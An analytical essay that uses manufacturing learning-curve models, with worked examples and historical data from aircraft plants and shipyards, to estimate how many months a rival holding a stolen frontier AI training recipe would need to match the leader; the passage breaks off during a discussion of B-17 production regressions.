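# Estimating how long a stolen AI training recipe leaves a rival behind, from learning-curve parameters

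## The recipe, the experience it leaves out, and the learning curve

A frontier AI model is a very large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers produce one in a training run, a single computing job in which thousands of specialised chips work in sync for weeks or months. The weights start out random. The chips pass text through the network, measure the error in its predictions, and shift each weight slightly in the direction that reduces that error. They repeat this hundreds of thousands of times or more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a state-of-the-art general-purpose model at hundreds of millions of dollars in data, computing power and talent. That cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and the largest runs will pass $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continues,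 so nobody does a full-scale run just for practice.

A thief inside a developer's systems could take the trained weights, which are the finished product, or the recipe. The recipe is everything about training the model that people can write down, including code, settings, data procedures and design documents. The leader is the organisation whose recipe is stolen, and the rival is the one that gets a copy.

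A recipe specifies the network's architecture, the rule for updating its weights and the size of each update. It also specifies the mixture of training data, the filters used to clean it, the numerical precision of the arithmetic, and how to split a model too big for one chip across thousands of chips. It may include the results of many small experiments, such as scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate a model's error to its size, the amount of training data and the computing power used to train it. A developer can use these formulas to choose a model's size before paying to train it.

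The recipe does not supply the experience of carrying it out. Chips, cables and power supplies fail during a job of that length, and because the chips work in step, one bad part can stall all of them or, worse, corrupt the arithmetic without stopping it. Training can also become unstable, with the loss, a running measure of prediction error, jumping when it should drift down. Engineers must then decide whether to wait for it to recover, go back to a copy of the weights saved some hours earlier, skip the stretch of data before the jump, or make the updates smaller. Waiting is fine if the jump is harmless, but otherwise it can waste days of computing on the whole cluster.

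Engineers do write some of this down. Gradient clipping, a standard guard against oversized updates, takes a few lines of code, and incident logs record what people tried and whether it worked. A thief therefore gets a fuller recipe from a leader that documents its failures well. The rest is tacit knowledge, which people use but have not written down and may be unable to. The term goes back to the philosopher Michael Polanyi. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026), which draws on Polanyi, contrasts a thin rule, which spells everything out like a cooking recipe with exact measurements and timings, with a thick rule, which relies on experience and interpretation. A training recipe contains both thin rules, such as "Use this update size", and thick ones, such as "Go back to the last good copy if the loss looks unhealthy".

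*What Papers Don't Tell You* (2026), a study of how to reproduce machine-learning papers automatically, offers a more practical definition. Tacit knowledge there means the decisions that a paper alone does not settle but that someone could recover with more resources, and it comes in three kinds:

- Relational knowledge concerns what a method reuses or adapts from related work. Anyone who has the related code can recover it, so a rival holding the leader's whole codebase gets most of it free.
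- Somatic knowledge comes only from running the code and watching what happens, for example judging from the training logs whether an implementation is correct.
- Collective knowledge consists of conventions that show up only when one compares many implementations across a community.

Somatic knowledge is the expensive kind for a rival to acquire, because it comes from running the code, which at frontier scale occupies a large cluster for weeks. Reproducing a research paper is a far smaller job, so the classification can help identify what knowledge will be missing, but not how much.

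### What a stolen recipe is worth

In July 2026 the American research institute RAND published *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to protect training know-how from theft. It defines an algorithmic insight as any new technique, method or piece of design know-how that makes AI systems substantially better, for instance more efficient, more capable or easier to deploy. The definition covers methods for the main training run, for the refinement that follows it, and for running the finished model cheaply. It excludes weights, raw datasets, computing power and general knowledge that is already public.

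An insight in this sense differs slightly from a recipe, because an insight has to be novel, whereas a recipe includes every routine setting needed to make the job run. An insight can also include what researchers carry in their heads. The RAND team's example is a training recipe held in the codebase, the company's internal documents and the memories of the people who developed it. A thief who copies files gets the code and the documentation, but has to draw the rest out of the developers in conversation or hire them.

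Brass-Gershovich and colleagues distinguish stealing weights from stealing insights. Someone who steals weights can run the model at once, with no further research, while someone who steals an insight gets no model to run but can apply the insight to successive generations of models. They argue that an adversary who had obtained the core techniques of reinforcement learning from human feedback (training a model on people's judgements of its answers) before they were published could have improved every large language model it trained from then on.

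They add that a stolen recipe is valuable only to an actor with enough compute, data and engineering talent to execute it. An actor without these resources might still sell the recipe to a better-resourced one, or use it to close one particular gap. They explicitly do not try to assess how much time or money a given theft would save, though they note that some forecasting studies have attempted it. They instead provide a qualitative catalogue, built with the help of 20 experts, of 44 ways to steal insights and the defences against them.

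That choice is defensible for a security manual, but it leaves a gap. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues tell organisations to weigh each insight's value against the cost of protecting it, and that value depends partly on how soon a thief could use the insight. They also point out that some insights confer an advantage for only weeks and others for years. Suppose a rival needs six months to make a stolen technique work. The theft gains the rival very little if everyone else will discover the technique in eight months, but the six-month delay hardly matters if the technique would otherwise have stayed secret for five years.

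A rival can count compute and data and, up to a point, buy them. Engineering talent is harder to measure, and the RAND study treats it as a threshold that an actor either meets or does not. But part of that talent grows with each large job an organisation runs, and manufacturing researchers have been measuring this kind of growth for ninety years.

### The learning curve

A learning curve, or experience curve, describes the fall in cost, time or defects per unit as experience accumulates. Its usual form is a power law:

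y(n) = a × n⁻ᵇ

Here y(n) is the cost of the nth unit, a is the cost of the first, and b, the learning exponent, sets how steeply cost falls. Doubling n multiplies the cost by 2⁻ᵇ, whatever n was to begin with. That factor is the progress ratio, p:

p = 2⁻ᵇ

Suppose the first unit takes 100 hours and the progress ratio is 80%. The second unit takes 80 hours, the fourth takes 64 and the eighth about 51. The exponent b is about 0.32, and on logarithmic axes the curve is a straight line with a slope of −0.32. Saving the first 20 hours takes one extra unit of experience, saving the next 16 takes two more, and saving the next 13 takes another four. A rival starting from nothing therefore makes the early savings quickly and the later ones more slowly.

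An 80% ratio was the common finding in aircraft assembly. In *Profit from the Learning Curve*, Hirschmann (1964) writes that the fourth plane needed 80% as much direct labour as the second, and the hundredth 80% as much as the fiftieth.

The classic source is "Factors Affecting the Cost of Airplanes", a 1936 article by T. P. Wright, director of engineering at the Curtiss-Wright Corporation. According to Mishina's *Learning by New Experiences* (1999), Wright plotted the cost of an airplane, and the components of that cost, against the airplane's place in the production sequence, and got straight lines on logarithmic scales. The samples were small even after years of collecting data, with fewer than 150 aircraft in one series and fewer than 40 in another.

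Accounts differ on what Wright measured. Mishina describes the result as labour per unit. Colasuonno (1967), in *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*, reports that it was the cumulative average, meaning the mean labour per aircraft over all the aircraft built so far. The difference changes the early numbers a lot. If the average falls from 100 hours to 80 when the second unit is finished, the two units took 160 hours in total, so the second took 60. The fourth took about 45, against 64 on the per-unit reading. Over a long series both versions approach the same slope. Their shapes differ most over the first few units, and anyone counting frontier training runs will have only a few units to work with. The formula above uses the per-unit version.

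Wright's claim was also narrower than its later reputation suggests. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer state it as a conjecture about a given model of airplane built by a given plant, and Colasuonno notes that Wright assumed no major changes during construction. In AI, a rival is equivalent to a different plant, and successive frontier training runs rarely produce the same AI model.

Wright also did not attribute the whole effect to learning. Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, observes that Wright was careful not to describe the results as a learning curve. Mishina quotes causes from Wright's 1936 article that include greater proficiency among workers, fewer changes to disconcert them, set-up time spread over more units, and more tooling and standard procedure, which let less skilled people do the work. A thief can copy standard procedures and tool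 designs once a company has written them down, but proficiency stays with the workforce. So even the original curve mixed gains that stolen documents could transfer with others that they could not, and the single number p does not separate them.

### How widely progress ratios vary

In 1984 John Dutton and Annie Thomas collected progress ratios from more than 100 studies. Lapré (2011) reports in *Inside the Learning Curve* that the ratios ran from 55% to 108%. The table applies both ends of that range, and two values between them, to a first unit that takes 100 hours.

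| Progress ratio (p) | Learning exponent (b) | 2nd unit | 4th unit | 8th unit | 16th unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.86 | 55 | 30 | 17 | 9 |
| 80% | 0.32 | 80 | 64 | 51 | 41 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 90 | 81 | 73 | 66 |
| 108% | −0.11 | 108 | 117 | 126 | 136 |

A ratio above 100% means that unit cost rises with experience. At 108%, each doubling adds 8%. This can happen when the product grows more complicated, when skilled people leave, or when managers wind a line down. The last of these happened on a small scale at Boeing's B-17 bomber plant in Seattle. According to Mishina's figures, direct labour per airframe fell from 142,837 hours in September 1941 to 15,316 in August 1944, then rose over the last few hundred aircraft to 21,357 by that December as the plant cut production.

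The extremes are rare. Way, Lafond and colleagues (2018) note in *Wright meets Markowitz* that the vast majority of the rates Dutton and Thomas collected lie between a 5% and a 40% fall per doubling, or progress ratios of 60% to 95%. Compton, Dunlap and Heim (1992) write in *Improving Quality Through the Concept of Learning Curves* that many manufacturers can expect a fall of 10 to 20% per doubling, or ratios of 80% to 90%. That narrower band is a sensible place to start, though within it the sixteenth unit could still take from 41 to 66 hours.

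Picking an industry that resembles AI training might give a better estimate. Hirschmann's rule of thumb is that work paced by people improves faster than work paced by machines. A job that is three-quarters assembly and one-quarter machining tends towards an 80% learning curve, an even split towards 85%, and a job that is three-quarters machining towards 90%. Training a model looks mostly machine-paced, since the chips do the arithmetic and the staff mostly monitor them, but the parts a newcomer is likely to do badly, getting the cluster to work and recovering from faults, depend much more on people.

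Hirschmann's oil-refinery data show the same split inside one industry. The throughput of a catalytic cracking unit, which is heavily automated, improved along a curve of about 90%. Restarting such a unit after repairs takes many specialists, and at one refinery the restart time fell by more than half over ten years. At a General Electric plant, the time to replace a group of parts during shutdowns followed a 76% curve. These figures are old and come from single sites, but they suggest using a steeper curve for bring-up and repair than for the run itself.

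Tacit knowledge makes it harder to choose a progress ratio. Lapré describes research on sixteen hospitals adopting a new, minimally invasive form of heart surgery. The hospitals learned at markedly different rates, and a follow-up study found that the differences were greater for aspects of performance that relied on tacit rather than codified knowledge. If AI training behaves the same way, an average progress ratio will be less reliable for a rival with a stolen recipe, because the recipe supplies the codified knowledge and the rival still has to learn the tacit part, where learning rates vary more.

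People have to work at turning experience into improvement. Compton and colleagues attribute the falling costs to conscious effort by managers and staff. Lapré cites a study of hospital nurses who, in 92% of 120 observed problems, patched the immediate trouble and ignored its possible root causes. An engineer who restarts a crashed training job without finding out why it crashed does much the same. Two rivals could therefore run the same number of jobs and gain quite different amounts of know-how.

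Researchers have often been careless with borrowed learning-curve ratios. Dutton, Thomas and Butler, in *The History of Progress Functions as a Managerial Technology*, reviewed sixty years of work on these curves and found that applied researchers had frequently ignored the contingencies that the leading theoretical studies stressed.

### From a curve to a number of months

No published study appears to have completed the calculation from these parameters to a delay in months for a rival that holds a stolen recipe. The algebra is short, since we solve only for how much experience the rival must gather before its performance comes close to the leader's, and nearly all the difficulty is in the four inputs.

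The progress ratio is the parameter for which manufacturing studies provide estimates. The experience measure is the quantity counted as experience, which could be training runs, computing power used, the largest scale reached, failures handled, or time. The choice of measure seemed obvious in an aircraft factory, because the product came in units, but it is not obvious for AI. A progress ratio estimated for one measure does not apply to another.

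The transfer share, θ, is the fraction of the leader's experience that the rival gains from the recipe at the outset. It ranges from 0, where the stolen files save the rival no practice, to 1, where reading them is as good as having done the work and missing experience causes no delay.

The last input is the pace of the rival's own training runs. A learning curve relates cost to experience, so converting a gap in experience into a delay requires knowing this pace. A rival that is five runs short needs five months if it can complete one run a month, and two and a half years if it can complete only two a year.

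## Turning a progress ratio into a delay in months

Besides those four inputs, the calculation needs a tolerance, x, which is how much worse than the leader the rival may perform and still count as caught up. A rival whose training runs cost 5% more than the leader's has caught up for most purposes, but one whose runs cost twice as much has not.

No published study has done this calculation, so the derivation here is original. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) uses similar language, comparing an engineer planning the next large language model to a user of Wright's curve, with tokens (the fragments of text a model trains on) in place of aircraft. But the engineer's curve describes how a model improves as it processes more text. The rival gets that curve with the recipe, as a scaling law, and it is unrelated to how well the rival's staff can run a cluster.

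Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* also gives an estimate, already in months. Its guess is that access to a company's private information is about as helpful as having all semi-public information, including rumours, from 2.5 months in the future. The median view among the company staff the author asked was similar. The estimate is about how much information helps someone understand where AI is going, so it leaves out the practice that a rival would lack.

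### The formula

Suppose the leader has N units of experience when the theft happens. On the learning curve its cost per unit is then a × N⁻ᵇ, and a rival with n units has a cost of a × n⁻ᵇ. The rival is within tolerance when

a × n⁻ᵇ ≤ (1 + x) × a × N⁻ᵇ

The first-unit cost, a, cancels. Solving for n gives the least experience that will do, n*:

n* = N × (1 + x)^(−1/b)

The rival starts with θN units, courtesy of the recipe, and adds r units a year. So

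delay in years = (n* − θN) / r

If the result is negative, the delay is zero. Writing k for n*/N, the share of the leader's experience that the rival needs, makes the structure easier to see:

delay in years = (N / r) × (k − θ)

N/r is how long the rival, at its own pace, would take to repeat the leader's whole history. The bracket is the share of that history the rival needs, minus the share it stole. A delay of zero means inexperience adds no time. The rival still has to get a cluster working and train a model, as an experienced organisation would.

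The algebra relies on the strong assumption that both organisations follow the same learning curve, with the same a and b. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* argues that a curve's shape depends mainly on how often the learner meets each kind of situation, and only secondarily on the learner. If so, two organisations running the same recipe on similar chips should learn along similar curves, because they would meet similar faults. However, the sixteen heart-surgery hospitals learned at very different rates, and Lapré notes that rates vary even between units of one organisation.

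The transfer share has a precedent in Spence's (1984) economic model of competing firms, where a firm's effective stock of research is its own accumulated investment plus θ times its competitors' total, with θ between 0 and 1. By the same logic, a rival that had already done m large runs would start from m + θN, or somewhat less, because it would have learned some of what is in the recipe from its own runs. The formula above sets m to zero, which probably overstates the delay, since an organisation able to use a frontier recipe has usually run large jobs before.

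### A leader with eight runs

As an illustration, suppose the leader has completed eight frontier runs (N = 8), the recipe carries half of that experience (θ = 0.5), and the rival can complete two runs a year (r = 2). With a progress ratio of 80%, b is 0.322. At a tolerance of 10%, k is 1.1^(−1/0.322), or 0.744, so the rival needs the equivalent of 5.95 runs. It starts with the equivalent of 4, and the remaining 1.95 take just under a year.

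The table gives the delay in months for other ratios and tolerances.

| Tolerance (x) | p = 70% | p = 80% | p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (exact parity) | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 5% | 20 | 17 | 11 |
| 10% | 16 | 12 | 2 |
| 25% | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The delay to exact parity does not depend on the progress ratio, so estimating it does not require the manufacturing literature. When x is zero, (1 + x) is 1, and 1 raised to any power is 1, so n* equals N whatever b is. The rival must do the four runs it lacks, which takes two years.

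In the rows between parity and 50%, a steeper curve means a longer delay. The rival gains more from each run on a steeper curve, but it also starts further behind, because the leader learned along the same curve. With θ at 0.5, the rival is one doubling short of the leader, so its cost starts at 1/p times the leader's. That is 43% higher at a progress ratio of 70%, 25% higher at 80% and 11% higher at 90%. With a 90% curve, the rival is nearly within the 10% tolerance on the day of the theft, despite missing four runs. With a 70% curve, its excess cost falls from 43% to 27% after one run, 16% after two and 7% after three.

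The zeros come from the same starting penalties. All three are below the 50% tolerance, so the rival counts as caught up before it has trained anything.

The smaller entries are less precise than they look, because a rival has to complete whole runs. Rounding up to whole runs changes the 10% row from 16, 12 and 2 months to 18, 12 and 6. Luck also affects the delay. Way and colleagues model cost as a random process that follows the experience curve only on average, and good and bad luck are unlikely to even out over two or three runs.

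The formula also gives the time the theft saves. Without the recipe, the rival in the 80% case would need all 5.95 runs and take about 36 months, so the recipe saves it two years. This saving, θN/r, doesn't depend on the progress ratio as long as some delay remains. RAND warns that theft of algorithmic insights could compress years of AI progress for an adversary. The two-year saving is of the same order, but it covers only practice in running jobs. Skipping the research that went into inventing the techniques would save additional time.

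### A leader that keeps training

The delay estimated so far is the time the rival needs to match what the leader could do on the day of the theft. An estimate of when the rival will be competitive also has to account for the leader's later runs.

Suppose both organisations do r runs a year. After t years the leader has N + rt units and the rival has θN + rt. The rival is within tolerance when its total is k times the leader's:

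θN + rt = k × (N + rt)

t = N(k − θ) / (r(1 − k))

This delay is the earlier one divided by (1 − k). In the 80% case, with a 10% tolerance, it grows from one year to about 3.8 years. By then the leader has done the equivalent of 15.6 runs and the rival 11.6. The rival is still four runs behind, as it was at the start, so it never reaches exact parity. But the gap matters less because it is now about a quarter of the leader's total, down from half. With a progress ratio of 70%, the delay grows from 16 months to 7.8 years, and at 90% it grows from 2 months to between 3 and 4.

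The delay depends heavily on the assumption of equal pace. If the leader does s runs a year and the rival does r, the delay in years is N(k − θ) / (r − ks), and a rival that starts outside the tolerance catches up only if r is greater than ks. In the 80% case, the rival must run at more than 74% of the leader's pace. If the leader does two runs a year, a rival doing four catches up in about 9 months and a rival doing three in about 15, but a rival doing one and a half would need more than 150 years.

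A rival could well progress faster than the leader on the same number of chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found that OpenAI and two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, used most of their research computing for research and development other than final training runs. It notes that companies able to learn from the frontier should in theory need to experiment less. A rival that has the leader's experimental results could put more of its computing into full-scale runs.

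In this model, a rival can also learn faster only by running more jobs, which Lapré calls the disappointing implication of the usual power curve. Real organisations can study their failures between runs. Lapré cites work on semiconductor plants where early improvements in yield, the share of chips that are usable, tracked cumulative engineering effort rather than production volume. A rival that studies its failures would close the gap faster than the model predicts from its run count.

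Continued access to the leader's files would help the rival even more. In Spence's model, knowledge leaks continuously, whereas the formula assumes a single theft. If the rival keeps receiving half of what the leader learns, each of the leader's new runs adds half a unit to the rival's stock. If both do two runs a year, the delay in the 80% case falls from 3.8 years to about 1.3 years. Cutting off the rival's access can therefore matter more than how much the rival took the first time, if the leader keeps training.

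### Adding forgetting

Organisations lose experience as well as gain it. People leave, and those who stay forget procedures they rarely use. Benkard, in *Learning and Forgetting*, modelled this for Lockheed's L-1011 airliner with a small change to the experience measure:

experience now = δ × experience last month + units produced last month

δ is the share of experience that survives each month. Benkard estimates it at 0.96, so 61% survives after a year and 39% is forgotten. That forgetting rate may be too high to use here. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, found much less forgetting in wartime shipyards than earlier researchers had, and possibly none. Benkard's figure is still useful for showing the direction of the effect.

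A leader that does a training run every six months keeps 78% of its experience from one run to the next. After eight runs, it has 3.95 runs' worth of experience. It can never have more than 4.6 runs' worth, because at that level it forgets as much between runs as it gains from each one.

The delay is shorter if the leader forgets and longer if the rival does. With an 80% progress ratio, a 10% tolerance, and the leader's standard fixed at the date of the theft, the delay without forgetting is 12 months. If only the leader forgets, its stock is 3.95. The rival starts with half of that and needs 2.94, which takes one run, so the delay falls to 6 months. If only the rival forgets, it needs a stock of 5.95 but can't exceed 4.6, so it never catches up. If both forget, the two effects roughly cancel and the delay is again 12 months.

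Forgetting on both sides helps the rival when the leader keeps training, because both organisations approach the same ceiling and the gap between them shrinks by 22% with every run instead of staying at four runs. This cuts the delay from 3.8 years to 1.5 years. If the leader stopped training for a year, its experience would fall from 3.95 runs to 2.4, and a rival that kept up its two runs a year would overtake it.

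These figures combine Benkard's forgetting rate with an 80% progress ratio from elsewhere, which isn't really legitimate. Benkard notes that when production is smooth, the same data can fit either a 20% fall in cost per doubling with no forgetting or a 25% fall with 5% forgetting. An analyst who leaves out forgetting therefore gets a curve that is too flat. For the L-1011, the fall per doubling of retained experience was 35 to 40%, or a progress ratio of 60 to 65%. If both the ratio and the forgetting rate come from Benkard, the delay behind a leader that keeps training is two and a half to three years, rather than the 18 months that the mismatched pair gave.

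Forgetting may also affect some of the rival's experience more than the rest. Staff turnover can't erase a stolen document, though the document may go out of date. If the experience gained from the recipe lasts and only the experience gained through practice fades, the rival loses less than these calculations imply.

### From higher cost to lost time

Each of these delays is the time until the rival's cost per unit falls to an acceptable level, which is not yet an estimate of how late its models will be. Manufacturing curves mostly track labour hours or money per unit, and higher unit costs delay the rival's models only if it can't cover them with money or chips.

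On the day of the theft, the rival's runs in the 80% case cost 25% more than the leader's. If the extra cost is computing, a run that takes the leader 100 days takes the rival 125 on an identical cluster. If the rival can get 25% more chips and use them equally well, it also finishes in about 100 days. On a run that costs the leader $400 million, the rival would spend an extra $100 million, which a government or a very large company could pay. A rival that can't buy advanced chips at any price would have to wait the extra 25 days.

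Frontier trends can also be used to convert extra computing needs into months. According to RAND, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A rival that needs 25% more computing than the leader for the same result is then about 2.6 months behind in efficiency. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, shows the computing used to train frontier language models growing fivefold a year, and 25% is about 1.7 months of that growth. By these two conversions, needing 10% more computing corresponds to about a month or less, and needing 50% more corresponds to three to five months.

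So the rival's organisation may stay worse than the leader's for the year it needs to bring its penalty down to 10%, while its models are only two or three months late. The shorter figure is more relevant to when a rival will have a comparable model, provided the penalty consists of extra computing.

A rival's higher average cost per successful run might come from occasional failures rather than a delay on every run. Suppose its runs are as efficient as the leader's, except that one in five fails completely. The average cost of a successful run is then 25% higher, because five attempts yield four models. Four times out of five the rival loses no time, and the fifth time it waits six months for another attempt. Extra money would reduce the delay only if it paid for a second cluster and a second team to run an attempt in parallel.

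Time and cost can also follow different curves for the same product. Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, gives both for the Liberty ships, the standard cargo ships that American yards built in the Second World War. The progress ratios in the table are rough because they come from a power curve drawn through each yard's first and last ship.

| Shipyard | Labour hours, first to last ship | Days, first to last ship | Ratio for hours | Ratio for days |
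|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calship | 1,735,000 to 475,000 | 273 to 48 | 86% | 81% |
| Richmond No. 2 | 1,164,000 to 352,000 | 159 to 27 | 87% | 81% |
| Bethlehem-Fairfield | 1,199,000 to 465,000 | 244 to 40 | 89% | 80% |
| Oregon | 1,058,000 to 530,000 | 253 to 25 | 92% | 76% |

Building time fell faster than labour at every yard. At Oregon, the labour needed per ship halved while the time to build one fell by 90%. In the eight-run example, with a tolerance of 10%, Oregon's ratio for labour hours gives no delay, while its ratio for building days gives 14 months. Curves fitted to elapsed time are therefore the ones to use for estimating a delay in months, but most published ratios come from other kinds of curve. The consulting firm BCG's experience curves are even further from measuring elapsed time. They track costs, which BCG wrote are best read as cash flows, and which include research, advertising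 and overhead.

The Liberty ships, which economists long treated as the cleanest example of learning on the job, also suggest that money can buy much of a learning curve. Thompson found in the archives that Calship had kept adding cranes, welding equipment and prefabrication space long after the first ships were under way, and that this investment accounted for a large majority of the rise in output per worker. After also allowing for lower quality and fuller use of the yard, Thompson found almost nothing left for learning to explain. If AI training is similar, a rich rival could buy most of what looks like the leader's experience. Benkard's airliner is evidence for learning without such investment, because Lockheed made few significant changes to its production process once building was under way, and labour per aircraft still fell to a sixth of its starting level by the 112th.

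### Which inputs matter most

The delay depends most on whether the rival can offset the penalty by spending more, which can cut a 12-month delay to a few weeks. The leader's pace relative to the rival's has the second-largest effect and can stretch the same delay to four years or make it permanent. The other inputs matter less. The table varies them one at a time around the 12-month case, with the leader's standard fixed.

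| Input | Range tried | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer share (θ) | 0 to 0.75 | 36 to 0 |
| Tolerance (x) | 0% to 25% | 24 to 0 |
| Progress ratio (p) | 60% to 95% | 18 to 0 |
| Leader's runs (N) | 4 to 16 | 6 to 23 |
| Rival's runs a year (r) | 4 to 1 | 6 to 23 |

The order depends somewhat on the ranges. N and r have no natural upper limit, and doubling N doubles the delay whatever the other inputs are. The range for the progress ratio is wide, but within the usual manufacturing band of 80% to 90% the delay varies only from 12 months to 2. Unlike the other inputs, the tolerance can't be measured. It depends on what the person asking wants to know, so a delay quoted without its tolerance has no definite meaning.

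The transfer share is a bigger problem because it is a real quantity with a wide range. Each increase of 0.1 in θ shortens the delay by 4.8 months in this example, whatever the progress ratio, until the delay reaches zero. At a ratio of 80%, moving θ from 0.4 to 0.6 cuts the delay from about 17 months to 7. Surveys of progress ratios don't help choose between those values, because they record how fast organisations learned from their own production, not how much they could have taken from someone else's files.

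## What to count as experience: runs, compute, largest scale or failures

The eight-run example measured experience in training runs, so the leader's first frontier run, on a cluster that would now look small, counted as much as its latest. Experience could instead be measured by the total compute used across all runs, or by the largest scale at which the leader has completed a run. Switching between these measures can change the estimate more than any plausible change in the progress ratio.

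### One run at the leader's current scale

Suppose again that the leader has done eight runs at two a year. Epoch AI puts growth in frontier training compute at about fivefold a year, so each run uses √5, or about 2.24, times as much computing as the one before. The rival completes a single run as large as the leader's eighth. To isolate the effect of the measure, give the rival no credit for the recipe. Its cost per unit then exceeds the leader's by this factor:

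(leader's experience / rival's experience)ᵇ

If experience is measured in runs, the leader has eight and the rival has one. The leader is three doublings ahead, so at an 80% ratio the rival's costs are 1/0.8³, or about 1.95, times the leader's.

If experience is counted as cumulative compute, the penalty is 21%. Taking the eighth run's compute as one unit, the seventh used 0.45 units, the sixth 0.2, and so on back to the first, which used less than 0.004. The eight runs total 1.81 units, and the rival has 1. The penalty would be 25% if compute grew fourfold a year and 18% if it grew sixfold, the two ends of Epoch AI's range.

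If only the largest scale matters, the two organisations are level and there is no penalty.

| Experience measure | Leader's total (rival = 1) | Penalty at p = 70% | p = 80% | p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of runs | 8 | 192% | 95% | 37% |
| Cumulative compute | 1.81 | 36% | 21% | 9% |
| Largest scale reached | 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Counting runs with the flattest curve in the table gives almost the same penalty as counting compute with the steepest. The choice between runs and compute therefore affects the penalty about as much as varying the ratio from 70% to 90%.

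The compute total is small because runs grow exponentially, so the latest run makes up most of it. If each run is g times as large as the one before, the latest run's share of the total approaches 1 − 1/g. With g at 2.24 that is 55%, so the eighth run uses more compute than the previous seven combined. Even after eighty runs, the total would be only 1.81 units. The share depends on how often the leader trains. It would be 80% with one run a year and 33% with four.

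The delay changes just as much with the choice of measure. Assume an 80% ratio, a 10% tolerance and a fixed standard for the leader. If experience is counted in runs, a rival that has completed one run needs about five more, which takes two and a half years. If it is counted in cumulative compute, the rival needs 1.34 units and has 1, so one more run of the same size is more than enough. If it is counted by largest scale, the rival has already caught up.

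The table understates the gap between the run-count and compute measures because it applies the same progress ratios to every measure, although a leader has only one cost history. If the leader's costs fell by 20% with each doubling of runs, they fell to 51% of their starting level over eight runs. Its cumulative compute grew about 500-fold over the same period, or nine doublings. Halving costs over nine doublings implies a progress ratio of about 93%, which lowers the rival's penalty on the compute measure from 21% to 7%. The penalty on the run-count measure stays at 95%.

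An organisation might also learn more from a larger run, but less than in proportion to its compute. Weighting each run by the square root of its compute, for example, gives the leader a total of 2.9 and the rival a penalty of 41% at an 80% ratio. The choice of measure therefore depends on how much more an organisation learns from a large run than from a small one. The leader's own records may not show this, because when compute grows at a steady rate, costs that fall by a fixed percentage per doubling of compute also fall by a fixed percentage per year. Learning that comes with compute then looks the same in the data as learning that comes with time.

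### Counting the large runs

Eight is a realistic number of runs for a leader. As of mid-2025, Epoch AI had listed 33 models that it believed took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, a threshold about half its estimate for GPT-4. OpenAI had eight of these models, Google six and Anthropic five. Meta, xAI, Mistral, Inflection and Z.ai had two each, and four other developers had one each.

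These counts are less certain than they look. OpenAI's eight entries include Sora, a video generator, and the reasoning models o1 and o3, which Epoch AI thinks were probably built on an existing large model. Without those three, OpenAI has five runs in the two years from GPT-4 to GPT-4.1. Epoch AI has no compute estimate for half of OpenAI's entries and four of Google's six. It infers that these models passed the threshold from their performance and the developer's resources. It also could not rule out that another 22 models passed it.

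Counts at higher thresholds are even smaller. The first model in Epoch AI's data above 10²⁶ operations was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. As of September 2026, the largest run Epoch AI knew of was Grok 4, released in July 2025 and trained with about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Fivefold annual growth would have made the largest run several times bigger by September 2026. Either the largest runs are growing more slowly or outsiders can no longer see them.

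Even a complete list of models would omit some training runs. Epoch AI's projections cover only models that developers have revealed, so they leave out failed runs and models that companies never disclosed. They also count a model and its later refinements once, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek made by training V3 further, count as one model. Coverage of smaller runs is patchy. In May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above 10²³ operations, but only 156 met the criteria for the dataset behind its projections.

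When the delay is estimated from the number of runs, these omissions make the leader's N too low and the estimated delay too short. The missing runs may also be especially instructive, since engineers could have learned more from a run they abandoned after three weeks than from the next one, which worked. An estimate based on largest scale barely changes unless the missing run is the largest.

The length of a training run limits how fast a rival can add to its own count of runs. Epoch AI finds that training time has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, based on 38 frontier language models. It also calculates that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because a developer that starts later can use better chips and algorithms and still finish first. The trend reaches nine months in about May 2027, with a range of 2025 to 2029. Working backwards along the trend gives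 a typical frontier run of four to five months in mid-2025 and seven to eight months at the end of 2026.

At that length, an organisation with one cluster cannot complete the two frontier runs a year that the eight-run example assumes. The rival's five extra runs would take about three years instead of two and a half.

### Peak output at a bomber plant

To find out which measure predicts performance, researchers need data in which the candidate measures do not all rise together. In most factories, monthly output, cumulative output and elapsed time all rise while labour per unit falls, so any of them will appear to explain the fall. Boeing's Seattle bomber plant is an exception, because production of the B-17 rose for two and a half years and then fell.

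Mishina analysed 40 months of records, from September 1941 to December 1944. Labour per airframe fell by 89% before rising late in the period. Many learning-curve studies only fit a simple curve with cumulative output as the sole input. Such a curve fits these records well. Labour per airframe falls by 27.9% with each doubling of cumulative output, a progress ratio of 72%, and the curve accounts for about 92% of the variation.

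Mishina then controlled for capital per hour of labour and the current rate of output, since a plant may be more efficient simply because it is busier, and compared three measures of experience. Elapsed time represents learning by thinking, and cumulative output represents learning by doing. The highest monthly output so far represents what Mishina calls learning by stretching, and it rises only when the plant produces more in a month than it ever has before.

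| Experience measure in the regression | Fall per doubling of cumulative output | Fall per doubling of peak output | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative output, no controls | 27.9% | – | 92% |
| Elapsed time, with controls | – | – | 98.1% |
| Cumulative output, with controls | 18.3% | – | 96.9% |
| Peak output, with controls | – | 30.7% | 97.8% |
| Cumulative and peak output, with controls | 3.5% | 26.5% | 97.8% |

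When the regression includes peak output, cumulative output adds almost no explanatory power. Its coefficient is −0.052 with a standard error of 0.065, which is consistent with no effect. The coefficient for peak output is −0.444, nearly four times its standard error.

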